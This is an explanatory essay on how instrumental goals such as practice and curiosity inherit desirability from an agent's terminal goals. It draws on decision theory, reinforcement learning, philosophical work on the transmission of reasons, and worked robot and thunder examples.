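# Instrumental and Terminal Motivation in Artificial Agents: How a Means Such as Skill Inherits Desirability from Its Goal

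## Wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means

An agent is anything that chooses what to do, such as a person, an animal or a machine with goals. Its terminal goals are the things it wants for themselves, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants only because it expects them to lead to something else it wants. Moral philosophers draw a similar line between intrinsic and instrumental value, and the corresponding terms in older writing on artificial intelligence (AI) are "supergoals" and "subgoals", or ends and means. The distinction is particularly relevant to learning. A learner spends much of its time practising and exploring, and achieves little while it does so. It may do this because it foresees a benefit, or because its designers or evolution inclined it toward such activity.

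In AI, the question came up in an argument about curiosity. In September 2000, a contributor to an internet mailing list wrote that a superintelligence without curiosity seemed impossible to engineer, because people would have to force-feed it all its knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied in a message headed *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that a machine meant to grant human wishes would seek knowledge to grant them better, even if it took no pleasure in discovery. He developed the idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length account of how to design an AI's goals, and later explained the distinction with everyday examples in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007).

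### Why "want" hides the difference

In one of those examples, someone wants chocolate, and a supermarket a mile away sells it. Getting there means driving, which means getting into the car, which requires the keys, so the person puts the keys in their pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The person immediately stops wanting to drive, get into the car or have the keys. They still want chocolate, so they take the keys back out of their pocket and phone for a chocolate pizza.

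A means can be replaced while the end stays the same. In an example from *Creating Friendly AI*, a commuter who loses the car keys might take the train to work instead. The same example shows that most everyday ends are also means to something further. A person drives to work to do a job, and does the job to make money. A chain like this stops at a terminal goal, which is wanted for itself.

English does little to mark the difference between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means. A man whose sister has pneumonia can say that he wants to save her and that he wants to give her penicillin. The verb is the same in both cases, as Yudkowsky notes in a 2007 essay, but new information can affect the two wishes differently. If the man came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish that she live does not depend in the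 same way on what he expects her survival to lead to.

In daily life the ambiguity does little harm, because people seldom lose track of their own plans. It causes trouble when they discuss goals in the abstract. Two people may both want less crime and disagree only about whether a gun ban would reduce it, yet each may still conclude that the other wants people to die.

The same essay raises a problem for the simple definition. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the speaker would withhold the penicillin, so his wish to save her seems to depend on the consequences. But a goal can be outweighed and still be wanted for itself. Her life still counts in favour of the injection, even though the loss of everyone on Earth counts for more. If penicillin no longer cured her, he would have no reason to give it.

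Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, a short reference entry, explains the distinction in terms of cause and effect. It treats reality as a web of events. An agent can judge an event's terminal worth by looking at the event itself, or at most at the history leading up to it, but the event's instrumental worth depends on what comes later. Adding up all the instrumental worth in a plan therefore makes no sense. Someone who credits the car keys, the drive and the supermarket each with the full worth of the chocolate bar they lead to counts the same bar three times.

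### Expected utility, reward and value

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, keeps means and ends apart by attaching different quantities to them. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Expected utility measures how good an action looks, given what the agent believes about its results. To compute it, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and adds up the products:

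EU(action) = sum over outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome, given the action)

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* applies this to the sick sister. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of giving penicillin is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and that of withholding it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent gives the penicillin. If the agent came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, the probabilities would change and the choice might too, but the utilities would stay the same.

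The figure of 0.9 rates an action, the injection, while the figure of 1 rates an outcome, her survival. Yudkowsky uses this distinction against a common argument that everyone is selfish. In his example, a philosopher claims that a mother helps her son only because it makes her happy. When told of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. This changes his claim from one about which outcomes she cares about to one about how she ranked her actions. Every agent that chooses by expected utility ranks its chosen action highest, whatever it cares about, so the reply is no evidence about her ends.

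In a model this simple, there are no instrumental goals, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental goals appear when an agent plans in steps, and desirability (how strongly the agent favours a state or act when choosing) passes back from the goal to the steps expected to achieve it. Yudkowsky treats them as a convenience of planning, because an agent with unlimited computing power could drop them and compare whole courses of action by their final results.

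In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error. It receives a number called a reward at each step, and training pushes it to accumulate as much reward as possible. The value of a state is the total future reward expected from that state. Suppose a program has fifty moves to escape from a maze and receives a reward only at the exit. The square next to the exit brings no reward, but its value is high because the program is about to get out. A square deep in a dead end also brings no reward, and its value is lower because the program may run out of moves.

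Reward thus corresponds roughly to utility, and value to expected utility, but designers choose the reward and can attach it to a means. Whatever they choose, a trained program may end up wanting the reward, the exit, or something that merely went along with both. The word "value" can also cause confusion, because Yudkowsky's "terminal values" are terminal goals, whereas value in reinforcement learning is a forecast that covers means as well as ends.

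### Useful behaviour, drives and ends

Nate Soares (2023), in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, distinguishes several meanings of "curiosity" in reply to people who expect intelligent machines to be curious, often because they think a mind could not learn otherwise. The word can mean a pattern of behaviour that helps a mind figure out the world, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until an explanation turns up. It can also mean the drive through which evolution produced this behaviour in humans, or something people care about for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun.

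A machine that is to achieve anything difficult will probably need curious behaviour. Soares argues that this does not show it will have the human drive, let alone value curiosity as an end. He also suspects that it will not value curiosity this way, but his argument does not depend on that forecast. He makes the same case about survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if a truck hits it on the way, so it has reason to reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks. It can work this out from what would happen to the coffee, without fearing death.

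One reader of the essay objected that this account does not explain how a machine becomes clever enough to plan its way into curious behaviour. A curiosity drive is an effective way to improve a learner's abilities, so developers may well build one in. That is a fair point about how machines come to have drives, and Soares does not rule drives out, but it does not change the difference between a behaviour, a drive and an end.

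Of these, the drive and the end are the hardest to distinguish, because people usually have both at once. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. A person watching may feel some kinship with it. But being fond of the impulse to investigate, in oneself or in a raccoon, takes more mental machinery than having the impulse. Similarly, an itch drives a person to scratch, but few people would list scratching among the things they want for their own sake.

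An installed drive is clearly not instrumental from the agent's side, since it moves the agent without any prediction of benefit. Whether it gives the agent a terminal goal depends on what "wanting for itself" requires. Arbital gives eating chocolate as an example of a terminal preference, provided the eater also approves of the enjoyment, and a bare urge doesn't meet that stricter standard. For humans there may be no clear answer. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that one could locate a person's ultimate goals in declared principles, in emotions, or in pleasure and pain, depending on how one looked at the system.

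### The agent's reason and the designer's reason

A kitten pounces on a piece of string and trips over its own paws. An adult cat that hunted this badly would starve, but little depends on the kitten's success, and its clumsy practice helps it become a competent hunter. Gwern explains play this way in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, and adds that kittens need it because a cat cannot pass its trained brain on to its young, so each generation has to learn to hunt from scratch.

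This explains why cats play, but not what the kitten wants. An attraction to small moving things is enough to make it play, even if it has no notion of adulthood or future prey. Hunger similarly makes animals take in nutrients, though they have no idea what a nutrient is. When people speak of evolution's "reason" for play, they mean the effect that caused the tendency to spread, not an intention. Human designers do have intentions, but what they build may not represent those intentions. A thermostat that starts cooling at 74 degrees and heating at 72 serves its owner's wish for comfort without representing comfort.

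*Creating Friendly AI* illustrates the gap with an imaginary adding machine that wanders among numbers. It adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, so an observer concludes that it is aiming for 67. Then it comes to 61 and adds 8. A machine that had 67 as its goal and calculated the difference would have added 6. This one has only separate reflexes, which its ancestors acquired one at a time because reaching 67 helped them reproduce, and it has not yet acquired the right reflex for 61. The reflexes exist because of 67, but the machine doesn't represent that number anywhere. Yudkowsky describes such creatures with a phrase that the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides used for organisms, "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers".

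Even in people, who can plan, a motive can be just as far removed from its evolutionary explanation. In *Playing Around with the Logic of Play*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2008) describes a man called Bob who loves playing with his puppy. This desire evolved because enjoying play with their young gave ancestral parents an advantage. Bob may be sterile and dislike children. The evolutionary advantage is not his motive, and learning about it would give him no reason to stop. He may also have instrumental reasons to play, such as exercise and relaxation, so one activity can satisfy a drive and serve a plan at the same time.

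Another reader's comment on Soares's essay suggests a way to distinguish the two kinds of reason. The commenter accepts that evolution instilled a dislike of dying because it helped to spread genes, but would not be content to die after learning that they had a million offspring. They might be persuaded if dying would achieve their own goals. Learning what its acts will bring about can change such an agent's choices, but learning its designer's purpose will not, unless the agent shares that purpose.

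### A robot that stacks parts

Suppose a robot arm's only terminal goal is correctly stacked parts. It does not care about graceful movement, praise from the engineers or being skilful. At first it drops parts, sets them down crooked and knocks over what it has built. It can start the real job straight away or first practise on scrap at a side bench.

Suppose the agent goes to the side bench. It picks up the same scrap block from several angles, lets go a little too early and then a little too late, and builds lopsided towers until they fall. None of these towers is a stack of the parts it cares about. An onlooker might well call this play, meaning repeated, varied activity in a low-stakes setting that does not directly achieve the agent's goal, whether or not the agent enjoys it.

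Several kinds of motive could produce these movements. The robot may predict that a steadier grip will give it more correct stacks later. Practice is then an instrumental goal, and the robot would have no reason to continue if it learned that scrap blocks behave nothing like the real parts. Alternatively, its engineers may have installed a drive toward unfamiliar movements because they hoped that skill would follow. The prediction of better stacking is then the engineers', and the robot could go on toppling towers after that prediction had failed. A robot that wanted practice as an end might even give up finished stacks for more of it, but it would then no longer want only correctly stacked parts. If a robot does want only that, and has no installed drive toward unfamiliar movements, practice at the side bench can attract it only because it believes practice will improve its stacking.

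## How desirability passes from a goal to what causes it

If the robot arm practises only because it expects better stacking, the practice must inherit some of the desirability of a correct stack. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky describes one way this can happen, which he calls a causal goal system. If the agent wants A and predicts that B will lead to A, B takes on some of A's desirability. B keeps this inherited desirability only while the agent still wants A and expects B to lead to it.

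The prediction has to be a causal link, meaning a belief that doing B makes A more likely than not doing B would. In symbols:

inherited desirability of B = desirability of A × [P(A if B) − P(A if not B)]

Suppose an agent rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing it at 8.94. The difference, 14.81, is A's advantage, which A can pass back to whatever causes it. If an event E has an 83% chance of causing A, and A will not happen without E, then E inherits 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If the agent then finds that one of A's expected results is worth less than it had thought, and its rating of A drops to 19, A's advantage drops to 10.06 and E's desirability to 0.83 × 10.06 = 8.35, even though the agent has learned nothing new about E. If A had a 30% chance of happening without E, E would raise that chance by only 53 percentage points and would have inherited 0.53 × 14.81 = 7.85 at the start.

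Desirability can pass from a goal to a means through a false belief. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

### An AI that wants thunder

Yudkowsky gives a longer example in which an agent learns that its belief is wrong when it acts on it. An AI that wants a loud noise has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor, in a room with uncovered windows. It can detect little more than the scene's brightness in red, green and blue, and the room's loudness. One night, after the programmers have gone home, there is a thunderstorm.

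The AI notices that a spike in brightness, always of about the same colour, often precedes a swell in volume by up to thirty seconds. Brighter spikes are followed by louder swells, and sooner. This suggests that the spikes cause the noise. The AI also knows that it can make a smaller spike itself, because light from the monitor reflects off nearby objects into the camera. It considers flashing the monitor to make thunder.

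The agent assigns an 80% probability to the hypothesis that spikes cause noise, in which case a flash should produce a noise 95% of the time. It assigns the other 20% to the correct hypothesis, that some third thing causes both spikes and noise. A noise has a value of 100 and a flash has a value of −1. There is a 1% chance that real lightning will strike, which would also produce a noise 95% of the time.

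Flashing therefore has an expected payoff of 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, plus 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 = 0.19 from the chance of lightning. Doing nothing has an expected payoff of 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 = 0.95. After subtracting 1 for the act of flashing, flashing is better by 76.19 − 1 − 0.95 = 74.24, so the AI flashes the monitor.

The camera registers the spike, but no noise follows. Suppose 100 possible worlds fit what the AI knew beforehand. The hypothesis is true in 80 of them, and in those the flash produces a noise in 76 and happens to fail in 4. In the remaining 20, the hypothesis is false and the flash does nothing. The silence rules out the 76 noisy worlds and leaves 24, of which the hypothesis is true in 4. The AI's confidence should therefore fall from 80% to 4/24, or about 17%.

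A second flash is still worth its cost, but silence follows again and the AI's confidence falls to 1%.

| Silent flashes so far | Belief that flashes cause noise | Expected payoff of a flash | Advantage over not flashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 76.19 | 74.24 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.63 | 14.68 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.88 | −0.07 |

The AI now stops flashing. A noise is still worth 100, but flashing has lost its inherited desirability because the prediction that it would lead to a noise has failed. Yudkowsky concludes that a machine like this needs no built-in counterpart of pain or frustration to make it give up.

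How soon it gives up depends on how often it expected a flash to work. If it had expected a flash to work only half the time, one silence would have lowered its confidence from 80% to just 67%. Similarly, an AI that expected discoveries to be rare but very valuable could stay curious through a long run of fruitless exploration.

The calculation counts only the noise that the next flash might produce. Yudkowsky suspected, without proving it, that counting later attempts would not change the decision. That is right if the AI needs only one noise, but if it wants more, it should try a third time. The chance of success is a little under 1%, but success would teach it how to make noise at will, and each later flash would then be worth about 93. Even one such flash adds about 0.88 to the expected value of the third try, which exceeds the loss of 0.07.

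### Correlation and association

After two silent flashes, the AI still has good reason to expect thunder when it sees a natural spike, because the correlation is as strong as before. It has lost only the belief that making a spike would cause thunder, but that is the belief it needs when deciding what to do.

The philosopher Matthew Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, discusses a similar case taken from Niko Kolodny. A boxer has a "tell", a small movement he makes every time he is about to throw a punch. He is more likely to land a punch when he has just made this movement, but making it is not a means of landing one. Bedke answers that a means must itself help make the end more likely, and here throwing the punch does that.

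A designer could instead build a system that spreads desirability by association, so that anything that resembles or accompanies a desirable thing becomes desirable too, and stays so. In such an AI, bright spikes would become desirable because they came with thunder. It would flash its monitor on and off all night, and the lack of noise would not stop it. Its first flash would look just like the causal system's, and the two systems would differ only in how they responded when no noise followed.

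Yudkowsky argued that a causal system is more useful and smarter than an associative one, because it has to discover how the world works to find plans that work. He also predicted that a well-designed causal system would never run more than 1% slower than an associative one. He offered these claims as a challenge to other designers and reported no test of them. The thunder example shows why a failed attempt cannot correct a purely associative fondness, since the fondness never depended on the attempt's success.

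### Where a chain of means breaks

Desirability usually passes along a whole chain, so if C leads to B and B leads to A, C is worth doing for the sake of A. Suppose C brings about B nine times out of ten, and B brings about A nine times out of ten. Multiplying these gives C an 81% chance of bringing about A, but only if B leads to A as reliably when C produces it as when something else does. This condition can fail because "B" can describe many different events, and the ones C produces may all be among those that don't lead to A.

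The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example from Ryan Millsap. Kenny needs a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette, so he has reason to bake a loaf. Baking a giant loaf is one way to do this, but it would leave no flour for the cake. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a shopper who wants chocolate has to get into the car to drive to the supermarket. The shopper would not rip off the door with a steam shovel, because that would get them into the car but not to the supermarket.

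The philosophers Benjamin Kiesewetter and Jan Gertken describe a similar chain in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?* You have a reason to make your friend happy, and you could do so by buying him a present. You could buy the present with money stolen from him, and you could steal the money by killing him. Each step is a means to the one before it, but killing him would not make him happy.

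The solution is the same in both literatures. In a causal goal system, desirability is a tendency to lead to the terminal goal, so the agent must check whether C leads to A, not just whether it leads to B. For means that are not strictly necessary, Kiesewetter and Gertken likewise derive instrumental reasons directly from what someone has reason to do for its own sake. There is then no instrumental reason to kill the friend, however much it would help with the theft.

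### Adding up means, and doing without them

As with the chocolate bar, the figures along a chain cannot be added up. In the thunder example, a noise is worth 100, and the spike and the flash each inherit 76 from it before costs. All three figures come from the same possible noise, so their total of 252 counts it three times. Bedke refuses to count an end as a means to itself for a similar reason, since that would count the end's weight twice.

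Adding desirabilities makes sense when one means serves separate goals. If a walk into town will get someone both chocolate and a haircut, and they want each for its own sake, the walk inherits desirability from both.

An agent that calculated perfectly could choose its acts without assigning desirability to means, and Yudkowsky's formal version does not include them. The desirability of a possible world is the sum of the values of all terminal goals, each multiplied by how fully that world achieves the goal. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected desirability.

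No real agent can plan this way very far ahead. With ten possible acts at each step, there are 10^20 possible twenty-step plans. Even Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that relied on brute-force search, could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it evaluated positions partly by counting pieces, although only the result of the game matters.

Intermediate goals save effort because the world is fairly regular. Getting into the car usually makes it possible to drive, so a planner can work out how to get in separately from where to go. The steam shovel example shows the risk of planning each part separately. As a compromise, Yudkowsky suggests that the agent use such shortcuts to invent a plan but check the whole path to the terminal goal before acting.

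### The Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning has its own formula for passing worth backward, the Bellman equation, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over a of { sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)] }

Here s is the agent's present state, a is an action it could take, and s′ is a state that might come next. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ if the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for nine-tenths as much. V(s) is the value of the present state, the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it chooses as well as possible from then on. The sum averages over the possible next states, and "max" picks the action with the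 highest average.

Suppose the robot arm has one part to stack. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct stack and nothing for anything else. Once the arm holds the part, it stacks it correctly 80% of the time. Otherwise the part rolls off the bench and the attempt ends. The value of holding the part is therefore 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. When the part is on the bench, the arm picks it up 75% of the time and otherwise knocks it to the floor. With γ = 0.9, the value of this earlier state is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.54. If correct stacks stopped bringing a reward, a fresh calculation would reduce both values to zero, though a program that relied on stored values might be slow to update them.

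The equation resembles a causal goal system because earlier steps get their worth from predictions about later ones. But V(s) rates a whole situation, including what would happen whatever the agent did. During the storm, doing nothing is worth 0.95 to the AI because lightning may strike, even though doing nothing does not cause lightning. To find what an action contributes, one has to compare the value of the expression in braces for each action. The equation also discounts distant goals. With γ below 1, a distant goal passes back less worth even when the agent is certain to reach it, whereas Yudkowsky's examples reduce desirability only for doubt and cost.

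The equation also requires the state to include everything relevant to what happens next. Kenny's state would have to include how much flour he has left, so that the giant loaf gets a correctly low value. If the state included only whether he had baked a loaf, the same mistake would recur.

Finally, the equation assumes the probabilities are known, but the AI in the storm is still learning them. A designer can deal with this by making the agent's beliefs part of its state. This makes the calculation much larger, but it gives the third flash credit for what the AI might learn from it.

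### Which means inherit a reason

Philosophers discuss a similar process, the transmission of reasons. They ask whether having a reason to pursue an end also gives someone a reason to take the means. This question concerns what really counts in favour of an act, which may differ from what the agent finds desirable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wants a gin and tonic and believes a bottle contains gin when it contains petrol. A causal goal system with this belief would find pouring from the bottle desirable, but many philosophers would deny that the person has any reason to drink the mixture.

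Principles of transmission most often concern necessary means, those without which the end cannot be achieved. Even these principles seem to have counterexamples. Suppose a college can improve its policies only by unanimous vote, and one old don resists every change. Killing him is then a necessary means to better policy, but it sounds wrong to say that this gives anyone a reason to kill him.

Sufficient means, which guarantee the end, raise further problems. Someone who ought to take a job in Alaska could get there by plane, but should not fly if the ticket costs more than the job pays and a ship will take them for free. Letting reasons pass repeatedly to both necessary and sufficient means also leads to absurd results. Suppose you have a reason to eat lunch. To eat lunch, you must make it true that you either eat lunch or burn down the house. Burning down the house is sufficient to make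 that true, so your reason to eat lunch would give you a reason to burn down the house.

Many means help achieve an end without being necessary or sufficient for it. Kiesewetter and Gertken imagine a president with a mild headache who could end it by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill the president and hundreds of thousands of others. If every means inherits a reason, the president has a reason to launch. They propose that reasons pass only to necessary means and to the necessary parts of the best ways of achieving an end. People also have a general reason to take some means or other. Suppose you can rescue someone from an island by boat or by an exhausting swim of several hours. If you swim, you do what you had reason to do, which was to take some means to the rescue, even if you had no reason to swim in particular.

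Mark Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, defends the more generous view that even terrible means can inherit reasons. He tells readers that they have a reason to eat their car, because it contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. The claim sounds false, but it becomes a little easier to accept when he adds that this is about as poor as a reason can be. Schroeder concludes that people hear "there is a reason" as "there is a reason worth considering", and so mistake very weak reasons for none. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that the president still seems to have no reason to launch, even if everyone agrees beforehand that a reason may be negligible.

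This dispute makes little difference to an agent that compares totals. It will reject the missile whether the launch inherits a tiny amount of desirability or none.

### How much of the reason passes on

Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, ought to review a book. He can't review it unless he accepts the invitation, but if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. He probably has less reason to accept than a colleague who would finish the job. A causal goal system would give accepting little desirability, because it would take the professor's habits into account when predicting whether accepting would lead to a review.

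Kiesewetter had argued that Procrastinate still ought to accept, because if he ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do. Stephen White objected in *Transmission Failures* (2017) that this defence depends on principles that hold only with qualifications. Kiesewetter replied in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, maintaining that people ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do. The disagreement depends partly on whether someone deciding what to do now may take their own later failure as given. A robot that predicts its own behaviour faces the same issue, because practising a skill is useful only if the robot will later use it.

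Bedke offers a formula for how much weight a means inherits:

weight of the reason for an act = weight of the end × [P(end if act) − P(end if the worst available act)]

Bedke measures the desirability an act inherits by how much more likely it makes the goal than the worst option does. Suppose a writer has a 75% chance of finishing a paper by staying at home, 50% by going to the park and 25% by going to the cinema. If finishing is worth 100, staying at home inherits 50, the park 25 and the cinema nothing. Bedke uses the worst option because other comparisons give odd results. For example, if the writer would otherwise stay at home, comparing the park with staying at home would imply that going to the park isn't a means to finishing at all, although it is much better than going to the cinema.

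Yudkowsky's AI compares flashing with not flashing, which causes no difficulty because those are its only options. An agent choosing among more options should compare them all with the same baseline. Subtracting the same number from every option's desirability does not change how the options rank. The choice of baseline affects which acts count as means and how strong the reasons for them are, but not which act is best.

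On both accounts, an act becomes desirable by making the end more likely, not by being its cause. In one of Bedke's examples, an interceptor already in flight has a 50% chance of stopping a nuclear warhead. Firing a second interceptor would raise the chance to 75%. An electromagnetic pulse would raise it only to 70%, but because it would act first, it would be more likely than the second interceptor to be what stopped the warhead. Bedke sensibly prefers the second interceptor.

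A means can help cause an end without inheriting any desirability from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who is sure to give a patient a drug that relieves pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would relieve the pain instead. The second drug would help cause the relief, but the patient would have been just as well off without it.

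### Whether instrumental reasons are a kind of their own

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), the philosopher Joseph Raz doubts that means and ends involve any special kind of rationality, but he accepts that reasons for an end pass to the means. On what he calls the facilitative principle, someone with an undefeated reason to be in Oxford has a reason to follow any one, but only one, of the plans that would get them there, whether by car, train or bus.

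Raz holds that these reasons come from the worth of the end, whether or not the person has adopted it. He imagines a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to buy food for the child. A murderer, by contrast, does not gain a reason to buy poison just by deciding to kill someone.

Yet something has gone wrong when a person resolves to buy a car, knows that this requires making an offer, and never intends to make one. Raz regards this as a malfunction of abilities that people also use to choose ends. A teacher who cares about teaching well may fail, through weakness of will, to comment on students' essays. The same weakness could have kept the teacher from ever caring about good teaching. Raz concludes that the same standards apply to reasoning about means and about ends.

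Schroeder objects that Raz mostly assumes, with little argument, that having an end gives no one a reason. He adds that Raz's own view may imply that ends do give reasons. If people have any reason to let their minds work properly, they have a reason either to take the means to their ends or to give the ends up, and on Raz's view of reasons this would count in favour of each option. Schroeder also argues that taking the means meets the demand that comes with having an end, while giving up the end only escapes it, much as being released from a promise differs from keeping it. Kurt Sylvan's view, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, is closer to Raz's. He argues that philosophy can do without instrumental rationality, though he retains other requirements of coherence.

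Part of Raz's view holds by design in the purest form of causal goal system, where instrumental goals are only beliefs about what leads to the terminal goals. But such a system passes desirability from any terminal goal, good or bad, to whatever causes it. If the robot wanted crooked stacks, it would find it desirable to practice crooked placement, and Raz would still ask whether crooked stacks were worth having.

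*Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (White, 2020) proposes that an instrumental reason is a reason to do something for the sake of the end, not just a reason to do it. On that view, a robot that toppled scrap towers because of an installed drive would not be acting on the reason that better stacking provides, even if its stacking improved.

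## How practice and play become worthwhile as means

### When practice pays for itself

Suppose the robot arm stacks a part correctly in 20% of its attempts, and 40 practice attempts on scrap at the side bench would raise this to 80%. Practice uses up some of its limited attempts and produces no stacks. With 100 attempts, the robot can start work at once and expect 20 correct stacks, or practise first and expect 60 × 0.8 = 48. With 50 attempts, practice would leave only 10 for the real job, so the robot would expect 8 correct stacks, compared with 10 if it started at once.

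Practice breaks even at the number of attempts N for which both plans yield the same number of stacks:

0.8 × (N − 40) = 0.2 × N

The solution is N = 32 / 0.6, or about 53, so a robot should practise before starting work only if it has more than 53 attempts.

If each correct stack has a desirability of 1, practice inherits 48 − 20 = 28 when the robot has 100 attempts. If the engineers withdraw the goal, a correct stack is worth nothing to the robot, and practice inherits 28 × 0 = 0. Practice would still improve the robot's grip as much as before, but the robot would have no use for a better grip and would stop practising without being told to.

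Practice is also not worthwhile if the prediction behind it is wrong. If the robot learns nothing from scrap, practising first yields 60 × 0.2 = 12 stacks, 8 fewer than starting at once. An unsure robot should still practise if it thinks the full 40 practice attempts have more than a 22% chance of working.

These figures assume that the robot gains nothing until it has finished all 40 practice attempts. If each practice attempt added 1.5 percentage points to its success rate, a robot with 50 attempts could practise 18 times and then succeed in 47% of the other 32, completing about 15 stacks. The robot might also learn from real attempts. If it learned as much from them as from practising on scrap, it would have no reason to use the side bench unless dropping real parts did some harm.

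Engineers have built robots that make similar calculations. Vats, Harithas and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Practice*, gave a robot a fixed amount of spare time to learn to make breakfast. Toast earned a reward of 1 and required one new skill, starting the toaster. Hot oatmeal earned 2 but required two new skills, opening and closing a microwave. The robot practiced with the toaster when it had 30 attempts and with the microwave when it had 60.

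A robot that looks only one practice attempt ahead can choose badly, because much of the worth of an early attempt depends on the attempts that follow it. In an example from the same paper, one task is worth 1 and requires a single skill, while another is worth 4 and requires two others. The robot succeeds at each skill 10% of the time, and each practice attempt adds 10 percentage points. One attempt at the single skill raises the easy task's expected reward from 0.1 to 0.2. One attempt at either of the other skills raises the harder task's expected reward only to 0.1 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.08, which is less than the robot could already get from the easy task. The short-sighted robot therefore never starts practicing for the harder task, even though 18 attempts, nine on each skill, would make it certain to earn 4.

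The goal also affects what is worth practising. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that estimates how reliable each of a robot's skills is, how much one more try would improve it, and how much that improvement would help with the tasks people set. When the goal in a simulated playroom was to put two toys in a bin, the robot practised sweeping them in with a brush about 110 times per run and never practised dropping a toy in by hand. With only one toy to put away, the robot practised dropping about 306 times and never practised sweeping.

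The robot did not practise a skill just because it was weak at it. In another simulation, a rival program that always practised its least reliable skill wasted time on an impossible jump. Kumar and colleagues' program predicted that practice would not improve the jump, so it spent its time elsewhere.

### When the robot doesn't know what it will need

Suppose tomorrow's parts will all have the same shape, which is equally likely to be any of four, and each shape requires a different grip. The robot has 40 practice attempts today. If it spends them all on one shape, there is a 25% chance that tomorrow's parts will have that shape, in which case it will succeed 80% of the time. Otherwise it will succeed 20% of the time. Its expected success rate is therefore 35%.

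The robot could instead make ten attempts with each shape. If every attempt adds 1.5 percentage points, it will succeed 35% of the time whichever shape arrives, so the two plans are equally good. But learners often improve most in their first few tries at a new skill. Varied practice would be clearly better if ten attempts were enough to reach 50%, and worse if the robot learned almost nothing until its fortieth attempt.

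Uncertainty can therefore make practice look more like play. The robot would pick up one odd shape after another, though it had no job to do with any of them and would never need most of what it learned.

### The value of information

Trying things out can also be worthwhile when it doesn't improve the robot's skill at all, because it may help the robot choose. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to choose after learning something, minus the cost of learning it:

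value of information = expected result of choosing after learning − expected result of choosing now − cost of learning

Suppose the robot has 100 attempts and knows that a pinching grip works 60% of the time. It has never tried cradling the part from below, which is equally likely to work 90% or 10% of the time. That averages to 50%, so a robot that had to choose one grip now for all 100 attempts would pinch and expect 60 stacks.

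Five tries on scrap would almost always reveal how well cradling works. If it works well, the robot will cradle and succeed 90% of the time. If not, it will go back to pinching and succeed 60% of the time. The average is 75%, so the robot can expect about 71 stacks from its remaining 95 attempts. That is about 11 more than it could expect from pinching on all 100, so cradling is worth trying even though it looks like the worse grip.

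Information has this kind of value only if it might change what the agent does. If cradling could work at most 55% of the time, the robot would pinch regardless of what it learned, so a test would only waste attempts. The value also depends on how much time is left. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes a textbook problem with a row of levers that give different rewards, and too little time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some levers to learn how much the rewards vary, then stick with one.

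In these examples the agent knows what it might gain. People also investigate things without any particular benefit in mind, and sometimes they gain from it. Someone might dig up an oddly coloured patch of soil and find buried treasure. One could argue that no calculation would have led them to dig, so a machine needs an instinctive love of discovery.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* replies that a machine could learn from past cases in which idle investigation turned out to be useful. It might decide always to look into a strange squawk from the bathroom, but to dig up discoloured soil only when digging is easy. It could do so without expecting treasure in that particular patch, as long as it believed that investigating such things is useful often enough to justify the effort. This seems right to me about what is possible, though a machine would need enough experience, its own or other people's,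 to know which oddities are worth investigating.

When an agent has no particular benefit in view, the best use of its effort is often a trial that is safe, varied and fairly easy. If a trial takes almost no time or effort, even a small chance of learning something useful can justify it. A safe trial also leaves the agent able to make the next one. Variety matters because an agent learns little by repeating something whose result it can already predict.

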